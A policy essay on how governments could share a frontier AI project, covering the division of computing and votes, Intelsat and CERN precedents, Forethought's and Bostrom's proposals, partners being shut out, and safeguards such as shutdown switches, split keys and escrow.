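Here e is the fraction of hours that all n partners divide equally, and c is a partner's share of contributions. With ten partners and e at 20%, a country that contributed 40% would get 34% of the hours, one that contributed 10% would get 10%, and one that contributed 1% would get 2.8%. The smallest contributor could run a useful national programme, and the others would give up little computing time.

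Neither principle works well for the weights and training methods, because a country can contribute a lot and still be bad at keeping secrets. The Centre for Future Generations makes upper-tier access depend on cybersecurity, but it also reserves that tier for full members, who pay more, so a secure country with a small budget could still be shut out. The project could instead let every partner that meets the security standard apply for sensitive access, and approve only what the partner's work requires. Most partners would probably need the controlled service and the right to adapt the model, but not their own copy of the weights.

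### Military and intelligence use

CERN's founding convention excludes work for military requirements and provides for results to be published or made generally available. The "CERN for AI" proposed by the International Center for Future Generations would depart from both rules. It would run defensive programmes in cybersecurity, detecting disinformation and gathering intelligence on terrorist threats, and would keep some of this work secret. The centre acknowledges that advances in cybersecurity could also help attackers. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in a partner's software so that engineers can repair them could find the same weaknesses in another country's software.

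Under EuroHPC's rules, its supercomputers should focus on civilian applications, but the EU can require direct access to them for work it considers essential to its security and defence. EuroHPC's board decides how this access works in practice. The board can also set special rules for security projects that use the EU's computing time at gigafactories.

The Space Station may be used only for peaceful purposes, but the partner that supplied a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. This rule avoids a vote on every disputed experiment. It would work badly for a jointly trained model because no single partner supplied it, and if each government judged its own use, the restriction would barely limit what governments could do.

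Military use of computing time is easier to control than military use of weights. An operator can check who submitted a job and, within limits, what the job does. But an army that has a copy of the weights can run the model on its own network, where the other partners can't see how it is used. Offering the model only through a controlled service would solve this problem, but a military intelligence agency won't send secret documents to a service whose staff come from several other countries.

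The partners could install the model on sealed machines in the agency's building. The machines would limit what the model could do and keep anyone from copying the weights. The agency's documents would stay on its premises, but the partners would have to trust the seals, which skilled engineers with unlimited time might break. The partners would also learn little about what the agency asked the model. A simpler rule would allow joint defensive work, such as searching shared software for weaknesses, and require the partners' approval for anything else. Some governments might refuse to join on those terms, and a neutral country such as Switzerland might object even to the joint work.

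The agreement should also count military work against the computing allowance of the partner that requests it. If one partner's defence ministry needs a quarter of the cluster for a month, for example, those hours should come out of that partner's share. Without this rule, governments could claim urgency to take time from civilian researchers in other countries.

### What non-members might receive

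Countries outside the project could receive open models, pay to use the controlled service or join particular research programmes. The Centre for Future Generations proposes letting universities and companies from non-member countries take part in some programmes under strict security rules. A country can use a model without owning any of the project, so whether to give non-members an ownership stake is a separate question.

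EuroHPC is fairly open to outsiders. Users from countries associated with certain EU programmes can apply for the EU's share of time, and the board can grant time to users from any country, or to international organisations, when it has good reasons. Gigafactories will be stricter, as the governments and the European Commission must first approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that could raise security concerns. The Space Station is stricter still, as all its partners must agree before a non-partner can use it.

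For an AI project, requiring unanimous approval would make sense for access to weights but would be far too slow for ordinary use of a service. The partners could agree in advance on what every non-member may buy, and vote only on requests for more. They could also reserve some computing time for non-members. In the 50,000-chip cluster, a 2% share would be equivalent to running 1,000 chips continuously, or almost 9 million chip-hours a year. That wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model, but non-members could use it for medical research or to adapt open models to languages that no partner speaks.

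The partners should give some things away to countries outside the project out of self-interest. For example, if the model discovers a weakness in widely used software, those countries need the repair too, because criminals can use unrepaired computers anywhere to attack the partners.

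## Dividing ownership and votes

In most proposals, the partners vote on when a shared model is ready for release, who may license it and how much to spend on the next one, and their votes depend on their ownership stakes. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought bases its plan, used a single percentage to set each member's share of the costs, ownership, earnings and votes.

### Intelsat's first arrangement

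Intelsat's members began with a temporary agreement, signed in Washington in August 1964, that gave each member a quota (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). A member with a 10% quota paid a tenth of the construction cost, which the members estimated at $200 million, and owned a tenth of the satellites. The member also cast 10 of the governing committee's 100 votes and received a tenth of the income from user charges left after running costs.

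Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts that share at 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5%, but the two figures don't fit together. New members could take up to 17% of the total, and the original members' quotas shrank in proportion, so 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%. A starting share of about 61% gives the right minimum:

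61% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%.

The United States could therefore always outvote everyone else on ordinary matters. Fourteen important matters, including budgets, charges and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or about 73.5 votes at the start. Reaching that total required votes from both the United States and other members.

The margin determined whose help the Americans needed. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 votes, so the United States also had to win some European votes. But if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the margin for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5, which those three countries could supply, so the Europeans could delay such a decision for 60 days but couldn't block it. As new members joined and the old quotas shrank, the three countries' combined vote could fall to about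 7.1, and the Americans would then have needed another supporter.

The members took most decisions unanimously, but the voting weights may still have mattered, because every member knew how a vote would have gone.

### The permanent agreement

The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973 and replaced the negotiated quotas with investment shares based on actual use. A member whose share of the traffic rose from 4% to 6% had to raise its investment to match, and its revenue and votes rose too. Members that barely used the satellites still had to hold a small minimum share.

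A board of about twenty governors ran the organisation. Each governor represented one large investor or a group of smaller ones, and up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five members, however little they had invested. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. The other governors divided any excess equally, which helped those with the fewest votes most in proportion to what they already had. If the United States had earned 50%, the 10 points above the cap would have given each of nineteen other governors about half a point. A governor with 1% of the votes would then have had about 1.5%, and one with 10% would have had about 10.5%.

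If the governors couldn't agree unanimously, they could take an important decision in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it and together held two-thirds of the votes; or
- all but three of the governors voted for it, whatever their share of the votes.

The United States held 40% of the votes, enough to stop a decision by the first route. But any seventeen governors on a board of twenty could pass it by the second route, so the Americans now needed three allies to block a decision that everyone else wanted. A paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives lists the end of the American veto among the treaty's main changes. The member states also met in an assembly, where each had one vote, to discuss general policy and consider amendments. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to around a quarter in the 1980s.

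### What Intelsat achieved, and where AI differs

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached all the continents in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, which started in 1971, stayed small. Fibre-optic cables and regional satellites later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

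This record is good evidence that governments can jointly own a commercial technology and agree on how to run it, but weaker evidence that they can develop one together. The United States already had the technology and the money, and Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed. The Americans mainly needed foreign consent for radio frequencies and ground stations. Forethought points out that the United States depends more on allies for AI, because the chip supply chain relies on Dutch and Taiwanese technology. That should win the allies better terms, but it could also slow the negotiations.

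Military use is another difference between Intelsat and a frontier AI project. Armed forces built their own secret satellite systems, so Intelsat could concentrate on civilian traffic. A frontier model could serve both military and civilian purposes, so governments would be less willing to share it.

The smaller partners in an AI project may also grow weaker over time, because the leader might use its best models to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. In 1964, by contrast, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans accepted weak votes in return for a promise to renegotiate. The United States got control over the early technical choices, which it cared about most. It wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because these could serve poor countries with simpler ground stations.

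Forethought's draft treaty would replace its temporary terms within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the most important decisions might already have been made, and partners other than the leader might have little left to bargain with. Partners who expect the leader to get further ahead should insist on good terms at the start.

Votes based on use would also be easier to manipulate. A country couldn't easily fake millions of international telephone calls, but a ministry could inflate its use of an AI model by having software send requests automatically. Forethought's plan avoids this problem by basing votes on equity.

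### Forethought's plan

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Forethought chose the first five because they already share secret intelligence, and the other four for their role in the chip supply chain. Taiwan is also part of that supply chain, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China, other governments and large companies could then buy equity.

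| Holder | Equity | Pays for it | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | No | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Yes | Governments only |

A country is in good standing if it hasn't attacked members or tried to train very large models without permission. Half of the 10% would be split equally among these countries and the other half by population. If nearly every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% and Estonia less than 0.03%. The plan gives votes in proportion to equity, but it describes these countries as non-members and lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so it isn't clear that they would vote.

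Because this 10% is free, the investors bear the whole cost but receive only 90% of the equity. Of every $100 billion, the United States would pay about $58 billion, the other founders $17 billion and the later buyers $26 billion. The later buyers would join gradually, so their money would help to finance each new training run, but the founders would have to pay for the early ones.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make any ordinary decision alone. In Forethought's summary, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company develops the model, when to deploy it or release its weights, what limits to put on its values, and how to enforce or amend the treaty. The United States could block any of them, because the other holders together have only 48% of the votes.

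Whether the United States could also pass decisions that need a two-thirds majority alone depends on who buys the last 23% of shares. If governments bought them all and every share carried votes, the United States would have 52% and need another 14.7 points. The eight other founders together hold 15%, which is just enough. If even one of them with an average stake refused, the United States would need votes from other shareholders.

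But companies can't vote. If they bought the 23%, only 77 points of equity would carry votes:

US share of votes = 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%.

The United States would then meet the two-thirds threshold by itself. If the countries in good standing also had no votes, the US share of votes would be 52 ÷ 67, or 77.6%, and the United States would reach two-thirds alone if companies held only 12 points of equity.

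The same problem could arise on the first day. Forethought proposes selling the 23% in stages. Unless the treaty counts unsold equity in the total, the United States would start with 67.5% and fall below two-thirds only as other governments bought shares.

In that situation the founders' rule is the only check. It requires two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, to support a major decision, so the United States would need five of the eight others, and any four founders could block the decision. But the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. Under its wording, the United States could on its own release the weights or amend the treaty.

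The treaty's omission of the founders' rule is probably a slip, since Forethought includes the rule in both its summary and its detailed proposal. But courts and diplomats would work from the treaty. Intelsat's first arrangement required major decisions to have the largest member's votes plus a fixed margin. Copying it would give some protection even without the founders' rule, because the United States would need allies however much equity went to companies.

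### Why vote share is different from voting power

The United States' partners own 48% of the equity between them, but their votes could never change an ordinary decision. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures a partner's power to change decisions, which can differ from its share of the votes. To calculate it, analysts first list every group of partners that could pass a decision. A partner is critical to a group if the others in the group couldn't pass the decision without it.

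power of a partner = times it is critical ÷ times all partners are critical

The earlier partners A, B and C have 6, 3 and 2 units of computing. If each unit gives one vote and a decision needs 8 votes, three groups can pass it: A and B, A and C, or all three. A is critical in all of them. B is critical only in the first and C only in the second, because when all three vote yes, the decision would still pass without B or without C. A therefore has 60% of the power and B and C have 20% each, although B has 50% more votes than C. These figures are close to their Shapley shares of 67%, 17% and 17%.

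The next table applies the index to Forethought's plan, assuming that the eight smaller founders have equal stakes and that the countries in good standing vote as one bloc.

| Decision | Who holds the 23% | United States | Eight other founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major, with the founders' rule | Companies | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Major, with the founders' rule | One government | 21% | 65% | 14% |
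| Major, under the draft treaty | Companies | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major, under the draft treaty | One government | 52% | 12% | 36% |

When companies hold the 23%, the American share of power over major decisions rises from a quarter to 100% because the treaty lacks that sentence.

The founders' rule also makes the votes that the project wants to sell less attractive. A government that bought the whole 23% would have 7% of the power over major decisions, while a founder with less than 2% of the equity would have 8%. India or the EU might pay tens of billions for slightly less influence over the release of a model than New Zealand would have. Without the founders' rule, the buyer would have 21% of the power, but the founders would lose most of theirs.

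The index assumes that every group of partners is equally likely to form, which isn't realistic. Australia rarely opposes the United States on security, and a country that relies on American troops may not vote freely. The index also gives the United States just 25% in the second row, even though it is the only partner that can block a major decision alone.

If the eight smaller founders always voted together, the founders' rule would give them half the power over major decisions and the United States the other half. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, and the Americans insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. Some of those countries might again be reluctant to join a bloc against the United States.

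### One state, one vote

Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council, whatever it pays. In 2022, when CERN had 23 members, Germany, the United Kingdom and France provided about 48% of the contributions and had 13% of the votes. The other 20 states provided about 52% and could have outvoted them.

Large members can accept this because CERN's decisions rarely threaten their interests. The Council chooses physics experiments and sets a budget, and every member can use the published results. Members also try to reach agreement before they vote, because the laboratory would suffer if its main funders left. Members of a frontier AI project would find it much harder to agree on whether Germany's army may use a model, or whether to delay a release that would bring France billions in revenue.

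Equal votes also affect how the partners raise money. CERN bases each country's contribution on its national income, so a country can't choose to pay less and keep its vote. If contributions were voluntary, as they are in an EDIC, a government with an equal vote could pay the minimum and still help decide how to spend everyone else's money.

Partners could also require a majority both of states and of funding. In a project with ten partners, a decision might need the support of at least six states that had together paid at least 60% of the costs. This would prevent a few big contributors from forcing a decision on everyone else and prevent many small ones from spending the big contributors' money without their agreement, but either group could block the other.

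### Buying shares in AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to companies and let people and governments everywhere buy their shares. The companies would operate under the rules of the host country, which he assumes would be the United States, and could also be subject to international safety agreements. He thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this model, because some leading developers belong to listed companies and friendly foreign investors can often negotiate stakes in the private ones.

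In Bostrom's fullest example, one American corporation leads the field. The ownership limit for any one foreign country would be high, such as 20%. The company would issue three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could hold the other two, and the company would reserve the third for "key parties". Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, but they show how much an owner's share of the profit could differ from its share of control.

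| Class | Shares | Part of profits | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 vote each | 900 million | 90% | 31% |
| B, 10 votes each | 99 million | 9.9% | 34% |
| C, 1,000 votes each | 1 million | 0.1% | 35% |

Holders of 0.1% of the shares would have more votes than the public, which would hold 90% of the shares. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but a 20% ownership limit wouldn't ensure this unless it applied to votes as well as shares.

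Bostrom's main argument is practical. Investors, courts and governments already understand property rights, so a company needs no new treaty. Private money would reduce the burden on finance ministries. Rich and politically influential people in many countries would own shares, and would object if Washington tried to seize the company. Foreign rivals could also share the profits, which might make them slightly less eager to race, though Bostrom accepts that this wouldn't currently persuade them to abandon their own projects.

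He also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. An American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Worldwide ownership of company shares scores an estimated 0.90–0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

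Forethought's plan does better on the same measure, at least for money. If each country's stake is split equally among its people, the plan scores roughly 0.8–0.85, because several governments own equity and poor countries get some of it free. For control over ordinary decisions, though, the plan again scores about 0.96, because Americans alone make them.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government might stop a company from selling its best models abroad. After the American order of June 2026, stakes in the model's developer could still have earned the allies dividends, but wouldn't have restored their service. A government that wants reliable AI for its hospitals and ministries would also need a supply contract or a treaty, and Bostrom's model would then lose much of its simplicity.

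Bostrom concedes two further advantages to the Intelsat model. Other countries might see a project between governments as a more legitimate way to develop such an important technology than a foreign company. An intergovernmental project could also more easily exempt its members' shares from tax, whereas the country where a company is based would collect most of the tax on its profits. At the American federal rate of 21%, a company with $100 billion in taxable profit would pay $21 billion to Washington before foreign shareholders received anything.

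### Legitimacy, American control and deadlock

The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have only about 9% of the world's population. Forethought admits that this is unjust to most people but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give countries other than the United States a meaningful say. A worldwide project would take longer to negotiate, and the United States might refuse to join without a majority. Bostrom likewise answers the complaint about poor countries by asking what the realistic alternative is. He adds that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them. That would help Norway, which has a huge sovereign wealth fund, far more than Malawi. The free equity in Forethought's plan would also reach Malawi but would bring little or no influence.

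The comparison with an American national project is fair if that is what would happen otherwise. But a partnership of mid-sized economies is another alternative, one that would give its members real votes and probably a worse AI model. A government choosing between the two would have to decide how much influence to give up for better technology.

American control over "ordinary" decisions could also include many of the choices that determine how fast the project moves. Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a larger training run, setting the annual budget or hiring the project's leaders. The item "when to deploy a model" may not cover the project's own use of an unreleased model to speed up its research. The plan's physical safeguards, shutdown switches and divided weights, are emergency measures and couldn't replace votes on everyday decisions.

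The treaty should name those decisions and specify who classifies new questions. At Intelsat, the chairman of the board decided whether a matter was procedural or substantive, but two-thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule him. Forethought's draft treaty has no such procedure, so the United States could try to use a simple majority vote to classify a disputed matter as ordinary.

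Stronger protection for the smaller partners would make deadlock more likely. Under the founders' rule, four countries with perhaps 7.5% of the equity could block any major decision. The danger depends on what happens when the partners can't agree. A deadlock over releasing a new model would keep it private and lose the project time and revenue, while a deadlock over punishing a partner that broke the treaty would leave that partner unpunished. Because the plan treats excluding a willing investor as a major decision, four founders could also insist on admitting China against American wishes.

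Intelsat's 60-day rule suggests a way to reduce the problem. A frontier AI project could lower the voting threshold for budgets and contracts if the partners were still divided after a few weeks, because chips and staff cost money every day. It shouldn't do the same for releasing weights, because copies can't be recalled and partners who wanted a release could simply wait for the threshold to fall.

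## Whether a partner can rely on its promised share

Partners in a shared AI project pay before they receive their share, and their money buys machines located in only one or two countries. A government that has paid for two years of construction has no model yet and can't take its part of the data centre home. The host state can shut partners out of the site, or its legislature can forbid the project to serve foreigners.

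The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem for mines and oil fields in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company gets good terms before it digs a mine because the government needs its money. Once the mine exists, the government can raise taxes or take over the mine. The host holds back mostly because it would lose the money still to come. If foreign partners pay €8 billion a year into a project, shutting them out costs the host €40 billion with five years left, but only €8 billion with one year left.

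AI chips go out of date quickly, so the host of an AI project keeps needing new money, which gives its partners leverage. But if a model could do AI research by itself, the host might have little need for anyone else's researchers or funds. Forethought designed several of its safeguards for that case, in which the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

### Four partners that lost their share

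Britain lost its place in the atomic bomb project because of a law written by people who mostly didn't know what Britain had been promised. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt joined Britain's project to the much larger American one. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against third parties, or share its secrets with them, without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully. In September 1944 the two leaders also promised that cooperation would continue after the war until both agreed to end it.

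Britain's wartime nuclear agreements with the United States were secret deals between leaders, and the Senate never voted on them. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, then made it a crime to pass nuclear secrets to any foreign country. Britain had contributed scientists and early research, so there was no payment to refund. It had spent about £100 million on its own bomb by late 1951, tested it in October 1952, and regained close cooperation with the United States only through a new agreement in 1958.

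Iran bought into Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in southern France, in the mid-1970s. Iran lent $1 billion, and another $180 million in 1977, in return for an indirect 10% stake and the right to buy 10% of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its orders and asked for its money back. Eurodif claimed damages, and French courts let it freeze the loan repayments. Iran later wanted uranium as well, but France refused to deliver it. A settlement in 1991 brought the total repaid to Iran to about $1.6 billion and let Iran keep its stake, but gave it no uranium. American prices had more than doubled since the loans, so in real terms Iran got back less than it had lent.

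Turkey paid $175 million towards developing the F-35 fighter and planned to buy 100. In July 2019 it received Russian S-400 air defence missiles, and within a week the United States announced it was removing Turkey from the programme. Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion for aircraft. The finished jets stayed in the United States, and the US Air Force later bought eight of them. The partners' memorandum required them to settle disputes by consultation, not in courts or tribunals. Turkey was still asking for the planes or the money in 2025.

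Britain put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, before it left the EU. Galileo has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one for governments that is harder to jam or fake. A 2011 EU decision required non-members to negotiate agreements before using the encrypted service. In 2018, while Britain was still a member, the European Commission began keeping British firms out of security contracts. Britain got no refund. It spent up to £92 million planning its own system, which would have cost £3–5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020.

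Turkey's exclusion is the easiest to defend on security grounds. Russia could have used the S-400's radar to learn how to detect the F-35, and the other partners supported the decision. France also had a good reason not to send enriched uranium to revolutionary Iran, and more governments would have agreed after Iran's undeclared nuclear sites were revealed in 2002. But that reason doesn't explain why the loan wasn't settled until 1991.

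The two British cases are more mixed. Canadian and British investigators had found that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, was spying for the Soviet Union, and his arrest in March 1946 gave Congress a real reason to worry. But the Act shut out every country, whatever its record, and many of its supporters simply wanted to keep the bomb American. Over Galileo, the EU argued that a non-member shouldn't know enough to interfere with a system that EU armed forces would rely on. It didn't claim that Britain was hostile, and Britain had helped to write the rule that excluded non-members.

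A security reason can justify stopping a partner's access but rarely justifies keeping its money, so an AI agreement could have separate rules for each.

### The June 2026 suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model from the American developer Anthropic. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to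 its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | US government lifts controls | US government lifts controls |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Still only US organisations |

The letter justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Reuters. The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws and that the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities.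 Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check. The government's stated concern was access by hostile intelligence services, but the order also covered Dutch hospitals and Canadian programmers.

The order rested on a new legal basis. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department treated letting someone use a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to.

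Allies waited longer for access than the order lasted. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was offered access to Mythos before the order, then lost the offer. From 30 June nobody needed a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners to admit. ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months late, and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The government also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

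These users were customers, and partners in a treaty would have better legal claims. But a treaty that only promised access wouldn't have protected a project in the United States from this order. If the project's laboratory were in California, the order could have locked out the British, Japanese and Dutch researchers working there. And in American courts a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, so a repeat of 1946 would be possible. The partners should therefore ask Congress to pass a law, before they pay, that exempts them from needing export licences for the project's models. Congress could repeal the law, but that would take a public vote rather than a letter.

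The order's breadth may have helped foreign customers. American customers lost Fable 5 too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle the matter, and it did so within 18 days. A shared project would know which government each account belonged to. A similar order could then cut off the foreign partners and leave every American user online, which would do much less harm to Washington's interests.

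### Data centres in several states

Forethought would put half of the project's computing in the United States and half in the eight other founding countries. If those eight shared their half equally, each would host about 6% of the total. No government could then shut down the whole project by seizing the hardware on its territory.

The two halves aren't equally useful, though. The American half could sit on one or two sites and train a large model, while the other half would be too scattered to train one efficiently. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more hopeful because methods for training one model across several countries have improved quickly since 2023, but they say nobody has yet demonstrated the newer methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. Until somebody does, the other founders should put their half on one big site, even though that gives its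 host some of the power they wanted to deny the United States.

Running a finished model is much easier to spread across countries than training one. After an American seizure, the other founders could still run the model for their hospitals and ministries in their own data centres, provided they had the weights.

The other founders would still depend on American chips. Japan's Noetra project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors on Japanese soil, but Brookings points out that it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Washington couldn't easily remove chips that Japan had installed, but it could refuse to license replacements. If chips last four years and a quarter need replacing each year, the other founders would lose half of their computing after two years of refusals. Brookings suggests buying a reserve stock. This would delay the loss, but it would tie up money in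 hardware that loses value in storage.

### Shutdown switches

Forethought's proposal would also give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If the United States took over its half of the machines, New Zealand, for example, could turn them off.

Any operator can shut down a data centre remotely today, but a host that has seized the building can block the shutdown command by cutting the cable that carries it. A more robust design requires each chip to regularly receive a fresh, digitally signed permission to keep running, so cutting the cable would stop the chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a version of this design, called offline licensing, in 2024.

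The chipmaker is the weak point, because Nvidia writes the basic software that would check the permissions, and the American government could order it to write a version that skips the check. The founders would need to hold the signing keys for that software jointly, and engineers would have to build chips that resist tampering by a state with good laboratories and plenty of time. No one has tested such a system on a frontier cluster against a hostile host.

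Nine switches also mean nine ways to stop the project by mistake. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance a year of triggering its switch wrongly, because of an error, a hacker or a panicking minister. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁹ = 17%.

If two founders had to act together, and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to 1.3%. Requiring two founders would also make it harder for one government to threaten a shutdown in a dispute over contracts. The founders would lose little protection against the United States, because it couldn't prevent two other founders from acting.

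A shutdown switch works only on the machines it controls. If the host has already copied the weights to a military data centre, shutting down the project's own chips would cut off only the other partners.

### Splitting the key to the weights

For this reason, Forethought adds a third safeguard. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them.

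The mathematics is old and reliable. Adi Shamir published it in 1979. In practice the project would encrypt the whole file with one key and split the key. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The project draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 at each step, and gives the three people the heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off where it starts. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can start anywhere. For six of nine founders, the project uses a curve that takes six points to fix. (Real systems do the same with much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.)

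Any six of the nine founders can unlock the encrypted model. If the United States left and took its half of the project, the other eight could therefore still recover the model, provided they had their own copy of the encrypted file and a data centre to run it in. The United States couldn't unlock a stored copy without five of the others.

Splitting the key this way doesn't match the voting rules, under which the United States can veto any release of the weights. Six of the smaller founders, with about 11% of the equity between them, would have the technical means to override that veto. Doing so would break the treaty, but that might not reassure Washington, which would have paid for most of the model. It would probably ask for a key that never works without the US part. That would make the veto technically enforceable, but the other founders would lose their protection in the one case the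 split was meant for.

The split also does not protect weights that are in use. Chips need the weights in readable form to run a model, so while half of the machines are in the United States serving users, unlocked weights are in American buildings all day. Chips with "confidential computing", which Nvidia and others already sell, keep data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor. This protects much better against a dishonest technician than against a state. In 2025 researchers with physical access to the machines extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

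The problem is worse during training, because large runs are often interrupted. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3.1 model, about one every three hours. After each one, the chips reload the latest saved weights. Six governments can't approve a reload eight times a day, so the training site would need its own working key. If the run took place in the United States, American officials could take the newest model before the partners had split anything.

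Cryptographers can in principle run a model while its weights stay split across machines, so that no machine ever holds all of them. Ye Dong and colleagues did this in 2023 with a model of 7 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. It took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so a short paragraph would have taken most of a day.

Splitting the key therefore protects stored copies well, running copies poorly, and models in training hardly at all. The smaller founders would gain more if they could persuade Washington to let the largest training run take place outside the United States, because the host of that run gets the newest weights first. However, the other partners would then have the same suspicion of the new host.

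Forethought adds "if technically feasible" to this proposal. Its draft treaty divides computing between the United States and the others but includes neither the switches nor the split weights, so founders who relied on them could not invoke the treaty to demand either.

### Escrow, arbitration and compensation

Software buyers have long used escrow to protect against a similar risk. The supplier deposits its code with a neutral company, which releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops its service. An AI project could deposit encrypted weights, training code and instructions with a custodian in a neutral country such as Switzerland. The custodian could also hold a spare copy of the American part of the key and release it only if a tribunal found that the United States had shut the others out. This would reduce the conflict over the veto, though Washington would have to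 trust the custodian as much as its partners do.

If the project places each model in escrow when it is finished and the next one takes six months, the partners may recover a version that is half a year behind. They should test the deposit once a year by restoring the model from it, since missing instructions can make a complete set of weights useless. Escrow of ordinary software is routine, but no group of governments is known to have done it with a frontier model.

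A partner can also put its money in escrow. If it owes €10 billion over four years, it could pay a bank in sixteen instalments of €625 million, and the bank would pass on each one only while the partner's promised access continued. This limits how much the partner can lose at once. But it also makes leaving easier, and Leicht expects the United States to tempt individual members away from a project of mid-sized democracies, perhaps with data centre investments and exemptions from export controls. He would therefore have members irrevocably commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance.

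Which danger is greater depends on the project. In one led by the United States, a small partner has more reason to fear being shut out, so paying in installments suits it. In Leicht's project, no member dominates, and Britain or Canada is more likely to take a better offer halfway through than to be shut out. Those partners could pay early into a jointly controlled account, which would then pay the host in installments.

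Arbitrators would decide who had broken the agreement. Arbitration is well tested, and courts in most countries will enforce awards between companies. Awards against governments are harder to enforce, because courts usually refuse to let anyone seize state property that serves a public purpose. Arbitration is also slow, and a three-year case would outlast several generations of models. The International Chamber of Commerce has an emergency procedure in which an arbitrator normally decides within 15 days. An AI agreement could copy this procedure and require the host to keep serving a partner until the emergency ruling, unless there were signs that the partner was misusing the model.

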